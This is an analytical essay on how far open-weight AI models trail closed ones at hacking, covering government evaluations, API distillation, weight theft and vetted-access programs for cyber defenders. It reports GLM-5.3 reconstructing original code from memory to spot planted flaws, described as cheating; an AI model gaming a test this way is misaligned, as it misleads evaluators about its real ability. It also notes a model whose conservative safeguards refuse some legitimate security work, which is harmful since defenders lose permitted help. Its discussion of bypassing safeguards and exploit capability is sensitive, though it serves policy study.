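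Neither model's score had changed in between. Weights at that level took 64 days to become public, and this is the more useful figure for judging what withholding the weights achieved. The 93 days are the age of the best open-weight ability in early December, and that number goes up by one every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

The same difference partly explains a disagreement about GLM-5.3. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, put the model about four months behind leading American systems at hacking, according to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Epoch's estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the group's hacking index, between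 GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch measured the lag from those releases to October. Measuring to late August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, gives a lag of four to six months.

The lag between closed and open models could also be measured from an earlier date, because a closed model exists before customers can use it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Estimates that start at release therefore understate how far ahead the companies are. For misuse by the public, though, the release date makes sense as a starting point, since outsiders could not use the model before then.

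### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it thought most likely to be best at hacking. It began by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person who knows little about security, eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

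AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete break-in takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months combines the two kinds of test.

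AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

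The open models were cheaper to run. On short tasks that both models in each comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against 28 cents for V4-Pro. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help if a run failed through bad luck, but not if the model lacks the skill for the next step.

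Later that month, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine on which Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It still completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

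These results measure how far open models trail in score rather than in months. When a closed model makes a large jump, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did in April 2026, the score gap widens immediately without lengthening the lag in time. In July, Mozilla announced that open models were only 3% behind on performance, which could mean a lag of a week or half a year, depending on how fast the leading models are improving.

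ExploitBench scores also depend heavily on whether partial exploits earn credit. CAISI gives credit for 16 intermediate achievements, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% without completing any full exploits, whereas the leading American models completed 20 of 41 on average. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's July test but 14% in Anthropic's, which counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3's 12% in Anthropic's test therefore can't be compared with Kimi K3's 32.2%. Anthropic's method better reflects the danger, because an attacker needs a complete exploit, but it doesn't distinguish models that almost succeed from those that make no progress.

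### The lag in general ability

CAISI placed GLM-5.2 four months behind the closed frontier at hacking but six months behind overall, at the level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance.

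In the September edition of its survey of open AI, Mozilla used a different method, based on data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to complete it half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reached the same length about 4.4 months later. It also estimated that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

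If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months and then overtake them, but there is good reason to doubt that the trends will continue. A developer that catches up by working out what the leader did has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. The 11-month estimate assumes a lag of 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a closed-model doubling (4.4 ÷ 5.5), which shrinks by about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5).

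An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a somewhat tongue-in-cheek post on a company blog, extended a trend line on an Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the gap would close around 3 December. On that day Raschka, using a related index, measured a gap of 93 days.

Sources differ on whether the lag in general ability is shrinking. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that Epoch's average had risen from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka's figures go up and down, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, then 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated a similar comparison using Epoch's index instead of one from Artificial Analysis,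 and got a noticeably different curve.

Cloutier and colleagues think a single trend line is a mistake, because a benchmark stops being informative once models do well on it. They divide the history into eras, each beginning with a closed model that could do something new, and measure how long open models took to match it. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the present era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. Three eras are a small sample, and they admit that their choice of models was partly subjective. But their account explains why the gap between open and closed models can close and then open again, as it did when o1-preview appeared.

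They also found that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their combined tests of coding, research and office work, but they still preferred Fable for their own work. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. CAISI saw signs of the same problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test CAISI wrote.

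Memorized code can also inflate a model's test scores. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Comparing the original with the altered version makes the flaw much easier to spot. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it inflates the scores of both open and closed models and may not distort the lag between them very much.

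| Who measured | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking; overall | About 4 months; about 6 months |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months, counted back from October |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
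| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released them on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Between four and five months passed from the first limited use of Mythos Preview to the day anyone could download GLM-5.3, including the 11 days between Z.ai's announcement and its release of the weights.

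The answer changes with the starting date. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose it may have, the capability existed for more than six months before a rival's weights became public. Ordinary customers first got access to a model of this class in early June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards, about 11 weeks before GLM-5.3 arrived.

Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up is also debatable. It nearly had in Anthropic's test of browser exploits, but it still trailed on Epoch's hacking index in October, with a score of 160 against 165. By that measure, the lag had passed six months and was still growing. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra, a newer closed model, completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. "Four to five months" fairly describes the lag in building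 browser exploits, but it may be too short for carrying out a long attack from start to finish.

### Cheaper training

Training costs fall as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) modelled two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach any given level of ability. The performance effect is that developers who could already reach it get a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first, and everyone else gets it later.

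A simplified version of the idea gives a rough formula for the lag. Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level falls by a constant factor each year, and a follower has a smaller budget than the leader but knows the same methods. Then:

lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If costs fall to a third each year, a follower with a third of the leader's budget is one year behind, and a follower with a tenth is about 25 months behind. A follower would have to spend roughly 70% as much as the leader to be only four months behind.

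Z.ai probably spends less than Anthropic on training a model. CAISI gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. Revenue is a poor guide to what a company spends on training one model, and these figures come from different years, but the difference is so large that falling costs are unlikely to fully explain how Z.ai catches up. Followers also save money because they don't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments. Once they know from a released product that an approach works, they can concentrate on reproducing it.

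Z.ai also saved the cost of training a new base model by reusing GLM-5.2's. *GLM-5.3*, the company's page for the new model, attributes every improvement to further training and says that hacking ability grew faster than expected. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai used more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, along with artificially generated training environments. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only ten weeks after GLM-5.2 came out.

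### Distillation through an API

A developer can also learn from a closed model by buying access to it. In distillation, it sends the model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't get the closed model's weights and still has to pay for its own training. But it gets worked examples of how a stronger model plans a task, uses tools and corrects its mistakes, which are otherwise expensive to produce. An API keeps the weights private, but every answer it sells is possible training material for a competitor. (Researchers have also recovered small parts of closed models' weights through APIs, but not a whole large model.)

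In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Few of the accounts would look suspicious alone, so the provider has to notice that thousands of them are asking for similar things.

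The US government took up the accusation in April. A memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, described "industrial-scale campaigns" that used proxy accounts to avoid detection (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese companies.

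On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024: Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai and the three that Anthropic had accused. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' most far-reaching claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

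The dispute over Kimi K3 is a good test of that claim. In July 2026 Moonshot was accused of training the model on answers from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and some researchers were doubtful. The September advisory repeats the allegation, but Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla describes it as "asserted, and unshown". The dates give the doubters some support. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most about five weeks to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. It could have improved a nearly finished model in that time, but hardly built one. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, and Anthropic's February figures suggest that it did.

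Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 is strong at programming but weak at exploits, a possibility The Decoder raises in its headline. A model trained on another model's answers learns best what those answers demonstrate. Claude readily writes ordinary software, but its safeguards block most requests for working exploits, so there would be few good examples to learn from. The pattern would fit equally well if Moonshot had simply not trained Kimi K3 on security work. In either case, blocking such answers can only delay competitors, since GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits a month after Kimi K3's weights came out.

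The accusations are probably true at least in part, because Anthropic can see how its accounts are used and distillation is an obvious tactic for a competitor. It is unclear how much time distillation saved the accused companies. To find out, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the collected answers and compare the results, and only those companies could do that with their own models.

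### Stolen weights

A competitor that steals the weights gets the model itself with no lag, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and can run it without the safeguards on the developer's servers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model.

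The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. A connection of one gigabit per second can copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in three and a half hours. A developer can cap the traffic leaving the machines that hold its weights, and at a thousandth of that speed the same copy would take nearly five months. By then, an open-weight model might have caught up.

Whether theft puts a model in general reach depends on who steals it. A criminal or an activist might post the weights online for anyone to download, as somebody did with LLaMA in 2023. An intelligence service would more likely keep them secret, and the theft wouldn't show up in any of the measurements above. The published estimates therefore cover only what the public can download, and a developer worried about hostile states can't assume that it has four months.

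### Who can run the model

Most comparisons test open models on powerful servers, so they understate the lag for a person working alone. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. The developers of one popular program for running models consider eight of NVIDIA's newest chips enough to start with. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 49 of them would barely hold the weights. Mozilla describes such models as open but says most people who have them can't run them.

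Smaller open models are weaker. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored 52.6 and the best that fits on a single data-centre chip scored 40, which put them 10 and 23 points below the top. The best open model trailed the closed leader by only two or three points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the closed frontier within a year. Withholding a leading model's weights may therefore keep its capabilities from someone with one good gaming PC for closer to a year than four months.

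Slow hardware is also a handicap that benchmark scores don't always reflect. noze found in the footnotes to Z.ai's results that one exploit-building test adjusted the time limit to each model's speed. That is a fair way to compare skill, but somebody running GLM-5.3 on inadequate hardware would still have to wait for every answer.

A group that can't buy a cluster can get around most of this by paying a hosting company a few dollars for a task, or by renting bare machines, which is more private but takes more skill. The lag is shortest for people with both skill and a moderate budget, which describes many professional criminals better than teenagers experimenting at home.

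### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose a software company needs three weeks to search its product for flaws with a new model and five weeks to fix and test what it finds. Its customers then have about two months to install the update if the lag is four months, but only about a week if it is 64 days.

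Defenders seem to have used the time after April. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July reports a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview appeared. Once a flaw is disclosed, somebody can fix it, although a long list of flaws also burdens the people who have to fix them.

Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click a link. Once open-weight models can do this, a fix that sits in public code for weeks helps attackers before it protects anyone. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Four months is ample time to make this change to their release schedules.

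Other weaknesses will last longer than any lag measured so far. For example, a hospital may be unable to replace an old scanner that no longer gets updates from its maker. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's cyber security centre to get the basics right and to use AI for defence. This advice is sensible partly because it doesn't depend on predicting when the next open model will arrive. AISI also warns that its results apply only to hacking, so the lag may be different for biology.

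Withholding weights gives defenders more than one head start, because the closed models keep improving too. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 171 on Epoch's hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Defenders with the stronger model can keep finding flaws before attackers with open models do. But this only helps defenders who are given access by the developers and whose requests the safeguards allow, and only while the closed models stay ahead.

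## How does staged and vetted release work today?

Defenders benefit from a stronger closed model only if its developer lets them use it. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing larger and larger versions. In 2026 developers more often start with the full model and gradually let more people use it, or give different groups the same model with different safeguards.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

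Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with no plans to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

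Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and it wanted software owners to fix the flaws in their code first. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

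On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

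Limiting access to even this small group may have been hard. The Machine Herald (2026) relays a second-hand report that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos.

### One model in two versions

In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to offer a model like Mythos to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which does not have those blocks.

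These two statements can be reconciled. It is hard to stop attackers without also stopping defenders, and Fable 5 avoids much of that difficulty by stopping both. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work. Under this arrangement, imprecise safeguards mostly harm defenders without approval.

In August Anthropic added a way to benefit from Mythos without sending it requests directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Security companies can build the model into their own products in the same way. Someone who receives only a patch can't ask the model for an exploit. A list of flaws is more sensitive, though, and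 is safe to share only if the customer owns the code.

### OpenAI's vetted users and GPT-5.6

OpenAI started by admitting far more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred clear criteria and identity checks that it could increasingly automate.

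OpenAI was stricter with models it had trained to accept more hacking requests, which moved its practice closer to Anthropic's. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. On 30 April Altman announced that its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go to "critical cyber defenders" (Claw Times, 2026).

By August OpenAI was running vetted access under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training on security work and fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

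| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Switching off the system-level safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, because the model still had its refusal training. Blue is more useful for work such as analysing malware, which the model will do but a classifier might block. OpenAI had to train a different set of weights to let vetted users do the most sensitive work. A thief who took over a Red account could use nearly all the capabilities of those weights. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required all individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys.

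The first release of GPT-5.6 was also limited. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because doing so would keep the best tools from defenders and other customers. OpenAI also used the preview to test whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with ordinary work. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

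### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights. From the launch on 14 August, customers could use the model through Z.ai's API or subscriptions that started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Selected security partners got separate access in controlled environments, where they could help test the model. Z.ai planned to publish the weights two weeks after launch but published them after 11 days.

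Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control of the model at that point but defended the release, saying an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make attacks much worse.

The weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash were already public during the two-week delay for the larger GLM-5.3 model. Flash can also build working attacks, so the delay did not quite provide two weeks without a capable new open model.

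### Did defenders use the head start?

Anthropic's best-known result from Glasswing is that partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The best-known criticism is that only 217 flaws have been marked as fixed. The two figures cover different software, so dividing them doesn't show that defenders fixed about 2% of what they found.

In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the 10,000 to about 50 partners who had searched mainly their own products. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a ledger of those findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, used the ledger for *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*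 (2026) breaks down the ledger's entries as of 2 November.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Serious flaws that partners had found by May |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws of any severity from Anthropic's own scans |
| 7,349 | Those listed in the public ledger |
| 4,866 | Listed, reported to maintainers, not marked fixed |
| 217 | Listed and marked fixed |

The rest of the ledger consists of 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. About 4% of the flaws that maintainers knew about were marked fixed (217 out of 5,083). That is a fairer measure than 217 out of 37,966, since maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about.

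The true number of fixes is probably higher than the ledger shows, because maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws patched when the ledger showed 202. By November, Garrity had found 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic.

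Partners who owned their code seem to have used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than Anthropic's entire ledger lists for open-source projects. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Palo Alto Networks published a release with over five times as many patches as usual. These examples come from Anthropic, which presumably chose favorable ones. In its May update, Anthropic didn't report how many of the 10,000 flaws partners had fixed in total.

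Open-source projects did much worse. In early September, about two weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, fewer than 10% of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer. Over the next two months, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, and the number marked fixed rose by 15. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

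The reports also took time to check. Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical severity, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found no vulnerability in 19 and minor ones in the other six. Anthropic first tried to have people check each finding before reporting it, but by October they had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It then built a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. This is faster for Anthropic but shifts the work to maintainers, who were already short of time.

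Delays in reporting flaws are dangerous because attackers could find the same flaws or steal the unreported findings. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them, and thinks many of the duplicates arose because other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting in a queue. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, described Glasswing's collection of flaws as "a big target" in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026).

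Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

Access to the strongest model does not seem to have been the main obstacle to fixing software. In three weeks, companies patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code using Anthropic's scanning service, which was then running Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to any customer. A volunteer with a long queue of reports might gain more from paid help than from Mythos. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since in August it set up a $35 million fund for usage credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. However, the credits pay for more AI use,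 and someone still has to review the patches.

### Who decides, and what applicants have to prove

At first Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, and organisations spent two months lobbying it for a place. On 6 October it replaced this process with published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
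|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants have to show that they do red teaming professionally. A large testing firm can show this with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent work, such as a client reference.

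Because criminals have used stolen API keys, keys in this programme expire within seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will not allow API keys at all. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data, which closes one gap in its logs. OpenAI also checks identities and monitors use, but its *Request Daybreak Access* says its measures won't prevent all misuse.

Small applicants can now get some access quickly. In the spring, Claude blocked one independent researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon, according to the researcher's own account in AppSec Santa (2026). But freelancers who test clients' systems can't get Red Team Access, however good their record, and firms need separate approval to use their access on customers' behalf. OpenAI, by contrast, lets individuals apply for Daybreak Red. Glasswing's existing members moved into Anthropic's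 highest tier without requalifying for current models.

Defenders outside the United States face further obstacles. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including the laws of the country it operates in and the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access. In it, Anthropic also promises to be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These worries are reasonable, but an honest security team can do little about its country's laws.

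The US government also helps review every application for Specialized Access, so a German electricity company that wanted this access to test its grid would need a review involving a foreign government. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. When Anthropic restored the model, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page announced access for "a set of US organizations".

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this kind of work. That would answer the complaint that two companies choose which defenders get the best tools and also sell them. It would not help the German company unless other governments had a say in the body.

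### When to move to the next stage

A staged release needs a criterion for when to move to the next stage, and the three companies used different ones. Anthropic required stronger safeguards before it would release a model like Mythos to the public, and it planned to test them first on a less dangerous Opus model. It didn't state how often the safeguards could fail or how much legitimate work they could block, so outsiders couldn't check whether Fable 5 met the condition.

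OpenAI defines capability levels in advance. A model reaches its "Critical" level for hacking if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short because it found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but didn't turn them into a complete attack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra.

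OpenAI then slowed the release to do more testing and strengthen the safeguards. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and announced its release. Daybreak organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while access to the strongest hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers. Reaching the Critical level changed the safeguards and the order of access, but delayed the public release by only a few weeks.

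Z.ai staged its release with a set delay, whose length it announced before it had finished testing. That makes sense only if Z.ai expected good results or was prepared to extend the delay after bad ones.

The releases of GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 had similar delays, of 13 and 11 days. OpenAI could keep using what it learned. If a classifier blocked too much code review, for example, the company could loosen it in July and tighten it again in August. Z.ai could make such changes only on its own API, not to copies people had downloaded.

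The more lasting benefit of delaying open weights is that people can fix software in the meantime, but 11 days is very little time for that. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Glasswing was only six weeks old at that point, so the average presumably left out the flaws that would take longest. Users also need time to install a patch once it is released. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

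I think API access and open weights therefore need different tests. Before widening access through an API, a developer should know how often skilled attackers get past the safeguards and how much legitimate work the safeguards block. It can measure both in a limited preview. Before publishing weights, the developer should know what the model can do without refusals and whether maintainers have fixed the flaws the model has already found in their software, because anyone with the weights could search the same projects again and find many of the unfixed flaws.

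No common standard requires either test. Özcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. They also observed that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Critics argue that vetting keeps a model from many defenders without keeping its abilities from attackers for long. In June, Saxe complained in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders were being denied Mythos just as anyone could download an open-weight model that was nearly as good at hacking. Attackers could run that model without being monitored and sell access to one another. Axios reported that month that Z.ai's founder predicted an open model would rival Fable by the end of the year. In August, a small security team that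 failed Anthropic's checks could subscribe to GLM-5.3 for $18 a month, and so could attackers.

The usual reply is that attackers can't use a flaw that has been fixed, however good their model is. Ed Skoudis, president of a security training institute, told IT Brew that Glasswing was a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers got a later model. This also answers part of the complaint about large partners. Millions of small organisations use Windows, Chrome or Linux, and most of them couldn't have searched that code themselves even with Mythos. They gain more from Microsoft's access than from their own, if they install the updates.

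The reply doesn't apply to programs that a small company wrote for itself, or to the open-source projects where thousands of reported flaws are still unfixed. For those, vetting delayed attackers without giving defenders much they could use in time, so they could do little with what AISI calls preparation time. The delay was still worthwhile for the most widely used software, and Anthropic could have made it more useful by arranging help for maintainers before it started sending them reports.

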